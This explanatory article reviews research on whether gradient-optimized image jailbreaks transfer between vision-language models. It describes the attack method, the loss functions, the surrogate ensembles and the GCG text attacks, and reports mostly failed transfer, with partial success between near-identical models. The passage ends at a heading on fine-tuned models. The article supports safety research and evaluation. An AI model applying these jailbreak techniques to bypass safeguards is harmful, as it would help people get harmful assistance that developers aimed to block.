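# Do image jailbreaks transfer between vision-language models? The large-scale negative results

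## What is an image jailbreak, and why was it expected to transfer?

An image jailbreak is a picture that an attacker has optimized to make a vision-language model (VLM) answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse or answer less usefully. VLMs take images and text as input and write text, so the attacker submits the picture together with a typed request. The picture may look like coloured noise or like an ordinary photograph with faint static.

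By the middle of 2023, researchers could make such images for open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download. Closed models, which outsiders can use only through a website or a programming interface, were the bigger worry. An image made with an open model might also work on a closed one, which researchers call transfer. They had decent reasons to expect it. But in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open VLMs and found almost no transfer.

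### How a vision-language model reads an image

Most open VLMs are adapter-based, meaning that the developer trains a small network to join two existing networks, an image network and an ordinary language model. The image network is called the vision backbone, and is commonly CLIP or SigLIP. The small network is the connector, also called a projector or adapter.

When a user uploads a photograph, the vision backbone divides it into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A grid of 24 by 24 patches gives 576 vectors. The language model can't use these directly because they differ in length and meaning from the vectors that represent its text tokens (words or pieces of words), so the connector converts them. The language model then receives one sequence, part image and part text, and writes its reply one token at a time. *Prismatic VLMs* (2024), a study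 of how to build such models, describes the approach as treating the patch vectors as tokens and projecting them into the language model's input space.

Connectors differ between models. LLaVA, an early open VLM, used a single linear layer, while MiniGPT-4, another early VLM, used a larger module that compressed the whole image into 32 vectors. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of patches, which would reduce the 576 vectors above to 144. The overall structure has lasted, though. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introductory text, presents a modular design as the normal way to build a modern VLM, and *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a new model with the same sequence of encoder, projector and language model.

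This design helps an attacker because the probabilities of the model's replies vary smoothly with the pixels. The connector's output doesn't have to match the vector of any real word. If a pixel gets slightly brighter, the image vectors shift slightly, and so do the probabilities of every possible reply.

Developers of early-fusion models instead train them from scratch on images and text together, turning both into tokens in one shared space. Chameleon, a family of such models from Meta, encodes a picture as 1,024 vectors and then rounds each one to an entry in a fixed list of image tokens. Because of this rounding, the model's output doesn't change smoothly with the pixels. A small change to a pixel usually has no effect until some token flips to a different one. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) got around this by replacing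 the rounding step with a smooth approximation while they optimized.

### How gradients turn pixels into an attack

Given a request and an image, a vision-language model assigns a probability to every possible reply. The attacker picks a reply that complies with the request and changes the image to make that reply more likely. Testing pixels one by one would be too slow, so the attacker uses the gradient, which measures how much the probability of the chosen reply would change if each colour value of each pixel rose slightly. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and applying calculus backwards along the chain gives the gradient. The attacker moves every colour value a small step in the direction that makes the reply more likely, computes the gradient again, and repeats, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

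The same procedure can serve many requests at once, and many models at once, by adding everything up. Schaeffer and colleagues minimized a quantity of this form:

$$L(\text{image}) = -\sum_{\text{models}}\ \sum_{\text{requests}} \log\, p_{\text{model}}(\text{compliant reply} \mid \text{request},\ \text{image})$$

A low value means that every model in the sum assigns high probability to the compliant replies when given this image. These attacked models are called surrogates, and a set of several is an ensemble. A held-out model is any other model on which the attacker later tries the finished image.

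All of this requires the model's weights, because the gradient can't be computed without them. Researchers call access to the weights and gradients white-box access, and the lack of it black-box access.

Attacking through text is more awkward because a token can't be changed slightly, only replaced with another. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known text method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG searches for a string of tokens, usually gibberish, that the attacker appends to a request. It uses gradients only to shortlist promising token swaps, then runs the model on the candidates to see which swap helps.

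Image attacks have taken less computation than text attacks. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compared an image attack with an older text attack on MiniGPT-4, using the same objective for both. The text attack took about 12 times the computation and got a worse result. The paper also calculated that a small image occupying 32 token positions in MiniGPT-4 can take about 10^362,507 different values, compared with roughly 10^128 for 32 words from a vocabulary of ten thousand. Rando and colleagues estimated that a successful image attack on Chameleon needed about a third of the computation that GCG, a text attack, did.

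In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) also found that images were easier to attack than text. They built test cases in which a brute-force search had already found a text that would produce a given output, so any failure was due to the search method being tested. The better of their two text optimizers solved 11% of the cases, while their image attack on real VLMs worked every time. They guessed that a stronger text method would be found, and GCG appeared a month later. The gap between images and text was therefore partly due to immature text attacks, and Qi and colleagues had cautioned that no theorem guarantees it.

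### Universality is not transfer

An attack can generalize across requests or across models, and the two kinds of generalization are easy to confuse. In the invented example below, an attacker optimizes two images against model X, then also tries them on models Y and Z.

| Image | Model | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X (attacked) | works | works | works |
| A | Y (held out) | fails | fails | fails |
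| A | Z (held out) | fails | fails | fails |
| B | X (attacked) | works | fails | fails |
| B | Y (held out) | works | fails | fails |
| B | Z (held out) | works | fails | fails |

Image A is universal because it gets model X to answer all three requests, but it does not transfer. Image B transfers to both other models but works for only one request. The attacker wants an image with both properties, which would have "works" in every row.

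The word "universal" comes from work on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found a single faint pattern that makes a classifier mislabel almost any natural photograph it is added to. A universal image jailbreak is instead a single image that works across many different requests.

Universality turned out to be easy to achieve. Qi and colleagues optimized an image on a small set of hateful sentences that included no requests, then paired the image with 40 harmful requests of various kinds. On MiniGPT-4, the success rate rose from 49% to as much as 91% for requests about disinformation, and from 50% to as much as 87% for requests about violence and crime. The model already complied with about half of these requests when shown a harmless picture, so a raw success rate of 50% would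 not have shown that the attack worked. Any claim about transfer needs the same check against a no-attack baseline.

### Who would use a transferable image

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. A malicious user wants a chatbot to produce something its developer has tried to prevent, while a malicious third party plants an input where somebody else's AI assistant will read it. The third party may have to disguise the input, but the malicious user can use an image that looks strange because there is nobody to hide it from. Jailbreak experiments mostly assume a malicious user.

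An image jailbreak adds fairly little for someone who already has a model's weights, since fine-tuning (a short round of further training) can often remove the model's refusals anyway. It would matter more against closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, so attackers can't compute the gradients they would need to optimize an image against them directly. But if jailbreaks transferred reliably, an attacker could optimize an image on open models and then upload it to a closed one. Withholding the weights would then give much less protection than it seems to, and every good open VLM could be used to develop attacks on closed ones.

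### The three grounds for expecting transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues started from three earlier findings that together suggested that image jailbreaks would transfer. The models involved are long out of date, but the findings explain why a negative result was worth publishing.

The oldest evidence comes from image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a barely visible change to a picture can make a network mislabel it. Many other networks also made mistakes on the altered pictures, even when they had different designs or shared none of the same training data. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, turned this into a practical attack on commercial classifiers from Amazon and Google. They sent 800 queries to each classifier, trained a simple stand-in on the answers, and crafted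 altered inputs against the stand-in. Amazon's classifier mislabeled 96% of those inputs and Google's mislabeled 89%.

How well adversarial images transferred between classifiers depended on the attacker's goal. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested this on five large classifiers in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. Images meant to cause any mistake transferred easily. When they were optimized against one network, the others labeled only 5% to 39% of them correctly. Images meant to cause a particular mistake, such as labeling a dog as a sea lion, hardly transferred at all, and held-out networks gave the chosen label in 0% to 4% of cases. A jailbreak looks more like the second goal, since the attacker needs the model to comply and gains nothing if it merely becomes confused.

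Liu and colleagues partly achieved the harder goal, getting another network to give a chosen label, by optimizing each image against an ensemble of networks. When they used four networks, a fifth gave the chosen label in 11% to 46% of cases. On Clarifai, a closed commercial service with its own set of labels, 18% of these images drew a label close to the intended one, compared with 2% of images made against a single network. Ensembles were therefore an obvious next thing to try when image jailbreaks optimized against one VLM failed to transfer.

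The second reason to expect transfer was the success of white-box image jailbreaks. Carlini and colleagues attacked four open VLMs, including LLaVA and two versions of MiniGPT-4, and got the output they wanted in 100% of attempts. They counted an attempt as a success if the reply contained a chosen toxic phrase, which is much easier to achieve than useful help with a crime. Qi and colleagues had people judge whether the model had really complied, and still got high success rates. They also tried a few images on models they had not attacked and saw more toxic output, which was early but limited evidence of transfer.

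GCG was the third reason to expect transfer, and probably the most persuasive, because it involved jailbreaks of commercial chatbots. Zou and colleagues optimized strings on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open language models, then tested them on closed models with 388 harmful requests. The figures are the percentage of requests that succeeded.

| Closed model | No attack | One GCG string | At least one of several strings |
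|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The last column somewhat overstates the method's success because it gives the attacker several tries at each request. But a single string of gibberish, made without any access to GPT-3.5, still got it to comply with nearly half of the requests. It was natural to expect image jailbreaks to transfer at least as well, because images can be optimized more smoothly than text.

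Two details in the same paper should have tempered this expectation. Transfer was strongest to OpenAI's models, and Zou and colleagues suggested that this might be because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations. If so, the strings were transferring between related models. They also noticed that optimizing a string for too long made it transfer less well, because it overfit to the models under attack.

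By the spring of 2024, the evidence that text jailbreaks transfer looked even weaker. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the GCG procedure and tested the strings on 13 open models, measuring how far each string raised the rate of harmful replies above the no-attack baseline. The strings worked on some models but not on others, especially the six whose developers had trained them for safety on preference judgments (comparisons of better and worse replies). On three of those six, the average rise was zero. Strings optimized on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. Some of these failures were not specific to transfer, because GCG often struggled on the safety-trained models even when it attacked them directly.

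Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, and they considered their findings compatible with the original ones. They claimed only that GCG could not be relied on to find strings that work consistently across models, not that no strings could jailbreak the safety-trained models. A journal version followed under the milder title *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025).

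## How was transfer tested across more than 40 models, and what was found?

Before 2024, most papers on image jailbreaks tested only a few models, usually MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, another early VLM. Many of these models used the same few language models, which had no safety training. The papers also used different attacks and requests, and some gave a success rate without explaining how they computed it or giving the rate without the attack. Schaeffer and colleagues tested transfer on a much larger scale, using models that differed in known ways. They released their study in July 2024, and it appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the following year.

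### Choosing and building the models

Most of the models came from Prismatic, the suite of open VLMs that accompanies *Prismatic VLMs*. *Prismatic VLMs* examined which design choices improve a VLM's performance by starting from one standard design and changing one thing at a time, such as the vision backbone or the training data. A study of transfer needs the same kind of variation. If two models share a vision backbone but have different language models, a researcher can check whether the shared backbone helps an image jailbreak transfer.

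The Prismatic suite was also a practical choice because its code was easy to adapt to compute gradients with respect to the input image, which takes a lot of work with most VLM code. The developers had also released their training code, so anyone could build more models in the same way. The suite includes a close copy of LLaVA 1.5, then one of the leading open VLMs. The smaller version of the copy scores 76.8% on VQAv2, a standard test of questions about pictures, compared with 76.5% for the original.

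Prismatic's developers kept the vision backbone's weights frozen during training and updated only the connector and the language model. They had found that training the backbone as well made the models worse. This matters for transfer because any two Prismatic models with the same vision backbone turn a given image into the same vectors, and differ only in how they process those vectors.

The models in the study use CLIP, SigLIP, or a combination of SigLIP and DINOv2 as their vision backbone. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with captions, while DINOv2 learned from images alone and seems to capture more about where things are in a picture. The combined version joins the SigLIP and DINOv2 vectors for each image patch into one longer vector.

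The existing Prismatic models mostly used Vicuna or the base version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained only to predict the next token. Neither had safety training. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore trained 18 new VLMs, combining each of the three vision backbones with six more recent, safety-trained language models: Llama 2 Chat, Llama 3 Instruct, Mistral Instruct, Phi 3 Instruct and two sizes of Gemma Instruct. This was practical because a 7-billion-parameter Prismatic model takes less than nine hours to train on eight data-center GPUs.

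In the main experiment they attacked 30 models, one at a time. The numbers with a B are parameter counts in billions.

| Language model | Safety training of the language model | VLMs attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base version | no | 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base version | no | 6 |
| Vicuna 7B and 13B (copies of LLaVA 1.5) | no | 2 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | yes | 3 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | yes | 3 |
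| Mistral Instruct 7B | yes | 3 |
| Gemma Instruct 2B | yes | 3 |
| Gemma Instruct 8B | yes | 2 |
| Qwen Chat (in Qwen-VL-Chat) | yes | 1 |
| DeepSeek Chat 7B (in DeepSeek-VL) | not listed | 1 |

Fourteen of the 18 new models are in this table. The three Phi 3 models are missing, probably because of a technical fault. Schaeffer's code repository for the study, *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?*, lists their configuration as broken. A separate set of experiments used more models that were nearly identical to one another, which helped bring the total above 40.

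The collection is less varied than "more than 40 models" suggests. All but two of the 30 were trained with the same code, and 17 of them use a version of Llama 2, counting Vicuna, which is a further-trained Llama 2. None has a language model with more than 13 billion parameters. This similarity makes the images' failure to transfer more surprising, since related models ought to be the easiest to transfer between.

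### The requests and the target replies

Schaeffer and colleagues used three datasets of harmful requests paired with target replies. They optimized the image jailbreaks on each dataset's training split and measured the results on its test split.

| Dataset | Training pairs | Test pairs | Target replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 416 | 104 | a short agreement that restates the request |
| Anthropic HHH | 416 | 104 | harmful replies, edited by hand |
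| Generated | about 48,000 | about 12,000 | full replies written by a language model |

AdvBench comes from the GCG paper, whose text jailbreaks did transfer to commercial chatbots, so a failure to transfer with images can't be due to the dataset being unsuitable for transfer. But its target replies are so formulaic that an image could lower the loss by getting the model to agree in its first few words, whatever came next.

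The Anthropic HHH dataset began as conversations in which people deliberately tried to provoke models into harmful replies. Schaeffer and colleagues edited the replies and cut the dataset to the size of AdvBench, so that the number of examples couldn't explain a difference between the two.

The researchers built the Generated dataset to be larger and more diverse. They listed 51 harmful topics, then had Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, write 100 subtopics per topic and 20 requests per subtopic, for a total of about 102,000 requests. Claude consistently refused to write the harmful replies, so Llama 3 Instruct wrote them. Claude then rated each reply, and the researchers kept only the pairs with the top rating. This removed between 20% and 70% of the pairs, depending on the topic. The final coverage is uneven, with 1,643 pairs about kidnapping and 51 about academic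 cheating.

### The loss

The loss adds up the negative log-probabilities of the target replies, over all the training pairs and, in the main experiments, over either one attacked model or eight. In each term, model $m$ receives the image $x$ and the $n$-th request $q_n$, and $p_m$ is the probability it gives to the target reply $r_n$. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and its logarithm is a sum:

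$$\log p_m(r_n \mid q_n, x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T_n} \log p_m(r_{n,t} \mid r_{n,1}, \dots, r_{n,t-1}, q_n, x)$$

$T_n$ is the number of tokens in the target reply and $r_{n,t}$ is the $t$-th of them. A ten-token reply adds about 1.1 to the loss if the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, and about 23 if it gives each a probability of 0.1. A single attacked model that still gives the reply a low probability therefore makes the total much larger, so the optimization keeps changing the image until every model in the set gives the reply a high probability.

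The researchers started the optimization from either random noise or an ordinary photograph, and they describe no limit on how visible the changes could be. Many papers on adversarial images set such a limit. Without one, the attacker has much more freedom, so the attack should be stronger.

### Two ways of scoring success

The first measure is cross-entropy, the loss on the test pairs instead of the training pairs. It is quick to compute and can detect small effects. If an image made a held-out model slightly more likely to comply, but not enough to change its output, the cross-entropy should still fall a little. The plotted values lie between 0 and about 2, which suggests they are averages per token. If so, a value of 1 means the model typically gives the next token of the target reply a probability of about 37%, and a value of 0.1 means about 90%.

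Cross-entropy is a limited measure because it scores only one particular reply. If a model answered a request in full but in different words from the target, the cross-entropy might hardly change. A low value can also be misleading, especially on AdvBench, where it shows only that the model is likely to begin by agreeing.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had the models write replies and had Claude 3 Opus judge them. Using a scoring guide, Claude described how helpful and how harmful each reply was, then rated it from 1 (safe) to 5 (both harmful and helpful). They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and called the result the harmful-yet-helpful score. Gibberish and replies that are offensive but useless don't get high scores.

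An average score is harder to interpret than a success rate because quite different behaviour can produce the same average. A model that averages 0.25 may have given slightly harmful answers to every request, each rated 2 out of 5, or it may have fully complied with a quarter of the requests and refused the rest.

They also tried two smaller judges, LlamaGuard 2 (Meta's classifier for unsafe text) and a classifier that came with HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark. They dropped both because the verdicts often disagreed with their own reading of the replies, a problem other researchers had also noticed. They give no agreement rates for any of the judges, including Claude, so their choice of Claude rests on their own judgment.

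This is somewhat circular, because Claude also chose the replies in the Generated dataset. An image optimized on that dataset pushes a model towards the kind of reply that Claude had already rated as maximally harmful, which might inflate the attacked models' scores. But it seems unlikely to hide transfer, since an image that transferred would push the held-out models towards the same kind of reply.

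### Images optimized against one model

Every image took fewer than 500 optimization steps to jailbreak the model it was optimized against, but none jailbroke any other model.

For each model, Schaeffer and colleagues measured the harmful-yet-helpful score with the starting image, as a no-attack baseline, and again with the optimized image. The score rose sharply on the attacked models but not on the held-out models. The plots list the same 30 models as both attacked models and targets, so there are up to 870 pairs of an attacked model and a different held-out model.

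The images were also universal in the loose sense that they worked on requests from the test set too. Nobody tested whether they succeed on every possible input, as the strict definition of a universal attack requires.

How small an effect could they have missed? Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same model gets a somewhat different score each time. Schaeffer and colleagues saw scores vary by about 10 percentage points in either direction even without an adversarial image. A rough calculation suggests that this is reasonable. If a model fully complies with 25% of requests and the average covers 104 test requests, the standard error is at most

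$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{104}} \approx 0.04$$

A swing of nearly 0.1 should therefore occur occasionally by chance, so with hundreds of pairs, a few held-out models will appear to respond to an image. A real but tiny effect on a single model would be too small to detect. If that effect occurred across all the pairs, it might show up in the overall average, but they present these results as plots and don't report that average. They describe "little-to-no transfer" in the abstract, which is safer than their statement in the results that there was none.

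### Factors that made no difference

A single failure to transfer could have many causes, and a suite like Prismatic lets researchers check several of the obvious ones separately.

#### The vision backbone

Image jailbreaks don't transfer even between models with the same vision backbone. Eleven of the 30 models are Prismatic models with CLIP, which the developers froze during training. An image optimized against one of these models therefore produces the same vectors inside the other ten, but it doesn't jailbreak them. Its success must depend on how the connector and language model process those vectors.

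Resizing can't explain why jailbreaks failed to transfer between models that both use CLIP. It could contribute to failures between CLIP and SigLIP models, which take images at different resolutions, because resizing an image could destroy a delicate pattern.

#### The language model

Sharing a language model didn't help either. For example, an image optimized against Llama 2 with CLIP failed on Llama 2 with SigLIP. This comparison is less controlled, because Prismatic's developers train the language model along with the connector, so two VLMs that start from the same copy of Llama 2 end up with slightly different versions of it. They also have different connectors, and their vision encoders turn the same image into different vectors.

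Judging by their labels, the 30 models include six pairs with the same base version of Llama 2 and the same vision backbone. In each pair, one model had the same training data and budget as LLaVA 1.5, and the other had more data and longer training. Schaeffer and colleagues don't mention these pairs as exceptions to the general lack of transfer. This is slightly odd, because their separate experiments on near-identical models found partial transfer when only the data or only the length of training differed. The six pairs differ in both, which may be enough to remove the effect, or a weak effect may have been lost in the noise.

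#### Safety training

About half of the 30 models use a language model with safety training. These models took about as many steps to jailbreak as the others, and the images transferred no better or worse.

Safety training didn't slow the attack down, perhaps because much of its effect had already been lost. Lee, Kim and colleagues found that turning a language model into a VLM makes it less safe, even when the training data is safe. The VLMs that Schaeffer and colleagues built from Llama 2 Chat are therefore probably less cautious than Llama 2 Chat itself. The comparison shows that safety training of the underlying language model made no difference to transfer, but it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained the finished VLM to refuse.

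#### The starting image and the dataset

The result was the same whether images started as random noise or as a photograph, and it was the same for all three datasets. The plots for the 30 models use AdvBench, but images optimized on the Generated dataset didn't transfer between these models either. That dataset has full replies on 51 topics and more than a hundred times as many training pairs as AdvBench, so the failure probably isn't just due to images triggering a stock opening phrase in a way specific to one model.

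### Images optimized against eight models at once

Liu and colleagues had improved transfer between image classifiers by using ensembles, so Schaeffer and colleagues optimized an image against each of three ensembles of eight VLMs.

Each of the three images jailbroke all eight models in the ensemble it was optimized against. This success was measured on requests not used in the optimization, so the images hadn't just overfit to the training requests. But no image jailbroke any of the 22 other models in the set of 30.

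Jailbreaking eight models with one image was also surprisingly easy. It took about as many steps as jailbreaking a single model, and the cross-entropy ended up at the same level. There was little sign that changes suited to one model spoiled the image for another. If eight models constrain an image so little, its failure on a ninth is less surprising.

Schaeffer and colleagues kept optimizing for roughly a hundred times longer than it took to jailbreak the attacked models, and tracked the held-out models throughout. This tracking was useful because an image might have transferred early in the run and then overfit, as GCG strings can. Neither measure showed this. The cross-entropy result is more informative because it doesn't depend on which words a model generates and could have revealed a small shift towards the target replies.

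Two results suggest that the failure to transfer was not caused by a fault in the experiment, such as a bug that damaged the images before the held-out models received them. The attacked models went through the same kind of evaluation and were jailbroken. The partial transfer between near-identical models is stronger evidence, because it shows that the set-up could detect transfer when it occurred.

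Later researchers have mostly accepted the finding. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, try to explain why image jailbreaks behave so differently from text jailbreaks. That paper shares an author with the original study, so it is not an independent endorsement. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, note that existing gradient-based methods "transfer poorly" and propose a new method intended to transfer better.

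### What a failure means when the models already comply in part

Schaeffer and colleagues list nearly all the models they attacked in a table of recent VLMs, and mark every one as having had no safety training as a VLM. Some contained a language model that had been trained to refuse, but the complete VLM had no such training afterward.

This is slightly too strong for the Prismatic models, which probably had some defences, though weak ones. Their standard training data, borrowed from LLaVA 1.5, has about 665,000 examples, including 40,000 text conversations between users and ChatGPT. In some of these, ChatGPT refuses an offensive or unsafe request. When the Prismatic developers left the conversations out, a model based on Llama 2 produced openly racist replies, and they concluded that including the conversations gives "at least a minimal set of safeguards". They tested this only briefly,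 and mostly with prompts about racism, xenophobia and gender.

With defences this weak, the models often complied without any attack. Schaeffer and colleagues put the typical baseline at around 25%, and the near-identical models started at about 15% to 30%, depending on the experiment. When an image "failed" on one of these models, the model went on giving about as much harmful help as before. The result is therefore no evidence that the held-out models were safe.

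Partial compliance can also make a null result meaningless. If the held-out models had already scored 0.9, no image could have raised the score by much, but their score of 0.25 left plenty of room. In the experiments on near-identical models, the attacked model reached about 0.875. Taking those two numbers as a rough guide, an image half as effective on a held-out model would have raised that model's score from 0.25 to about 0.56, far outside the noise. An image a tenth as effective would have raised it to about 0.31, which would have been indistinguishable from chance on a single model. The experiments can rule out strong transfer between these models, and probably moderate transfer, but not a faint effect.

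The weak defences also make the failure more striking. The held-out VLMs already complied some of the time, so an image only had to make them comply more often. Strong defences therefore can't explain the failure, as they plausibly could for many of the GCG failures that Meade and colleagues found.

A model can get a low harmful-yet-helpful score at baseline because it refuses, or because it tries to help and gives a poor answer. Some of these models are small, and a vague or muddled reply from one of them would score low even if it wasn't a refusal. If most of the low scores came from poor answers, an image that removed refusals on every model might barely change the scores. Schaeffer and colleagues don't report refusals separately, so we can't tell how common each case was. But poor answers probably aren't the main reason for the low scores, because the same models gave harmful and useful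 replies when they were attacked directly, so they were capable of better answers than they gave at baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested no closed commercial models and used essentially one optimization procedure. They write that a different procedure might have changed the findings considerably, and they do not claim that no transferable image jailbreaks exist. Testing well-defended models would have helped in one way, because a low baseline makes transfer easier to see, as it did for GPT-3.5 in the GCG experiments.

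## When did image jailbreaks transfer at all?

After these failures, Schaeffer and colleagues made transfer as easy as they could by testing VLMs that started from exactly the same components and differed in one detail of training. An image optimized against one model partly worked on another when the two differed in their training data or in how long they had trained, but not when they differed in the number of training stages. Optimizing an image against several of these near-copies at once gave strong transfer.

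All these experiments center on one Prismatic model, called the reference model below. Its vision backbone is CLIP and its language model is the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. The connector is a small network whose weights start as random numbers. The training code described in *Prismatic VLMs* uses the same random numbers in every run, so the near-copies start with the same connector as well as the same pretrained networks.

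### Adding training data

The reference model was trained on LLaVA 1.5's 665,000 instruction examples. Three other models were trained on the same examples plus LVIS-Instruct-4V, LRV-Instruct, or both. LVIS-Instruct-4V contains detailed examples that OpenAI's GPT-4V wrote about photographs, and LRV-Instruct adds kinds of pictures that are rare in LLaVA 1.5's data, such as charts and scientific diagrams.

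Schaeffer and colleagues optimized an image against the reference model, where it reached a harmful-yet-helpful score of about 0.875. On the other three models, the image raised the score from about 0.15 to between 0.40 and 0.60. If the reference model also started near 0.15, the image had between a third and three-fifths of its full effect on the held-out models:

$$\frac{0.40 - 0.15}{0.875 - 0.15} \approx 0.34 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.60 - 0.15}{0.875 - 0.15} \approx 0.62$$

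This is well outside the random variation of about ±0.10. But the cross-entropy fell only slightly. Perhaps the held-out models complied in their own words, which would raise the judge's score without making the exact target replies much more likely.

### Training for longer

Schaeffer and colleagues next kept the training data the same and varied the number of epochs, or passes through it. They optimized an image against the model after one epoch, then tested it on versions trained for 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 epochs.

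The image worked best on the 1.25-epoch and 1.5-epoch versions and got weaker from there. On the 3-epoch version, the score was about 0.40 against a baseline of about 0.30, only about a sixth of the image's original effect. A rise of 0.10 on a single model could be chance, so the steady decline over four versions is better evidence.

Prismatic's developers found that performance improved until about two epochs of training and then levelled off. The jailbreak image, however, kept becoming less effective between two and three epochs, so two versions of a model with about the same abilities can respond quite differently to the same image. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that further training changes a model's internal representations in a way that undermines transfer.

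This makes the experiment with added data harder to interpret. The models with more data each made one pass through a larger collection, so they also trained for more steps. Some of the lost transfer may be due to the longer training rather than the new examples.

### Training in one stage or two

Many developers train VLMs in two stages. In the first, they train only the connector and keep the language model and vision backbone frozen. Prismatic's version of this stage uses 558,000 captioned images. In the second, they train the connector and language model together on the instruction data. The one-stage recipe uses only this joint training. Prismatic's developers found that the first stage brought no benefit and that dropping it reduced the training cost by 20% to 25%.

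Schaeffer and colleagues optimized an image against the reference model, which is a one-stage model. They found that the image did not transfer to the two-stage version, which had the same vision backbone, original language model and instruction data.

The two recipes differ only in the state of the connector when joint training begins, which is random in the one-stage model and already trained in the two-stage model. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore describe two-stage training as, in effect, a different initialization of the connector. They take the result as a strong hint that transfer depends on how a VLM passes the vision backbone's output into the language model.

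The connectors could explain this. CLIP is frozen, so it produces the same vectors from an image in both models, but each model has its own connector that converts those vectors before they reach the language model. If the connectors started from the same random weights and learned from mostly the same data, they probably still convert most inputs in similar ways. If they started from different weights, they may have learned different conversions that work equally well for ordinary photographs, and nothing in the training data would make them convert the strange vectors from an optimized image similarly. Gupta and colleagues later found that the connectors' outputs differed between every pair of VLMs they compared, which fits this explanation.

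The extra training is not a good explanation for the failure. The two-stage model saw 558,000 examples that the reference model never saw, but extra data didn't prevent partial transfer in the earlier experiment. The two-stage model also processed fewer examples in total, about 1.22 million over both stages, compared with 1.33 million for the 2-epoch version and 2 million for the 3-epoch version, which still seemed to respond a little.

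So the connector is a plausible cause, but the evidence comes from one pair of models. The two language models also ended up with different weights, because each adapted to its own connector. Schaeffer and colleagues don't report a cleaner test, which would be to train two one-stage models that differ only in the connector's random starting weights.

### Attacking several near-copies at once

These experiments involved nine models: the reference model, three with added data, four with longer training, and the two-stage model. Schaeffer and colleagues held out one model at a time and optimized images against one, two or eight of the others.

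When the researchers attacked two models, they picked ones as close as possible to the target, often on either side of it. To target the 1.25-epoch model, for example, they attacked the 1-epoch and 1.5-epoch models. To target the model with only LRV-Instruct added, they attacked the reference model and the model with both extra datasets. When they attacked eight models, they used every model except the target.

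Transfer improved markedly when images were optimized against two models instead of one, and again when they were optimized against eight. With eight, the images came close to the highest possible score on the held-out model. The two-stage model was the exception, because even an image optimized against all eight of the others didn't transfer to it.

Attacking eight models is clearly not enough by itself, because ensembles of eight more varied VLMs had produced no transfer. But the number does seem to matter among near-copies. Transfer improved when the ensemble grew from two models to eight, even though most of the added models were further from the target than the first two. This is plausibly because an image that works on eight slightly different sets of weights can't depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. It probably depends on something shared by a ninth model with the same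 origin, but not by a model whose connector developed separately.

This result would be hard to use against a closed model. The attacker would need several VLMs trained from the same starting weights as the target, including the randomly initialized weights of its connector, and outsiders don't normally have those.

### Does "highly similar" predict transfer?

Schaeffer and colleagues summarize these results by saying that image jailbreaks transfer between "highly similar" models. They say they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar" and list finding one as future work.

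No image transferred to the two-stage model, even though it shares its starting components with the reference model and differs in only one detail of training. That makes the two models "highly similar" in the most obvious sense, which is how the paper introduces the nine models, so similarity in this sense wasn't enough for transfer. We could say that the two-stage model wasn't highly similar after all, but if our only reason is that the images failed, then "highly similar" just means that images transferred.

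A narrower definition does better. Suppose two VLMs count as similar when every part of them, including the connector, started joint training from the same weights, and count as less similar the more their training has diverged since. This rules out the two-stage model in advance. It also makes similarity a matter of degree, which fits the gradual decline over the epochs. The trouble is that the definition comes from the same handful of experiments that it explains, so it needs testing on new cases. (Gupta and colleagues suggest a measurable alternative, the geometric alignment of two models' internal vectors.)

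The narrower definition also applies to a new case, fine-tuned versions of public VLMs. A developer who fine-tunes a public VLM starts from its finished weights, including the connector, and trains it a little more. By the narrower definition, an image optimized against the public model should therefore work to some extent on the fine-tuned version, and less so after heavier fine-tuning.

The realistic situation closest to the experiments above is an attack on a private model fine-tuned from an open one. Many companies build products on such models. An attacker can't download the product's weights but can download the original open model.

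### From a public model to its fine-tuned versions

#### Images that identify a copied model

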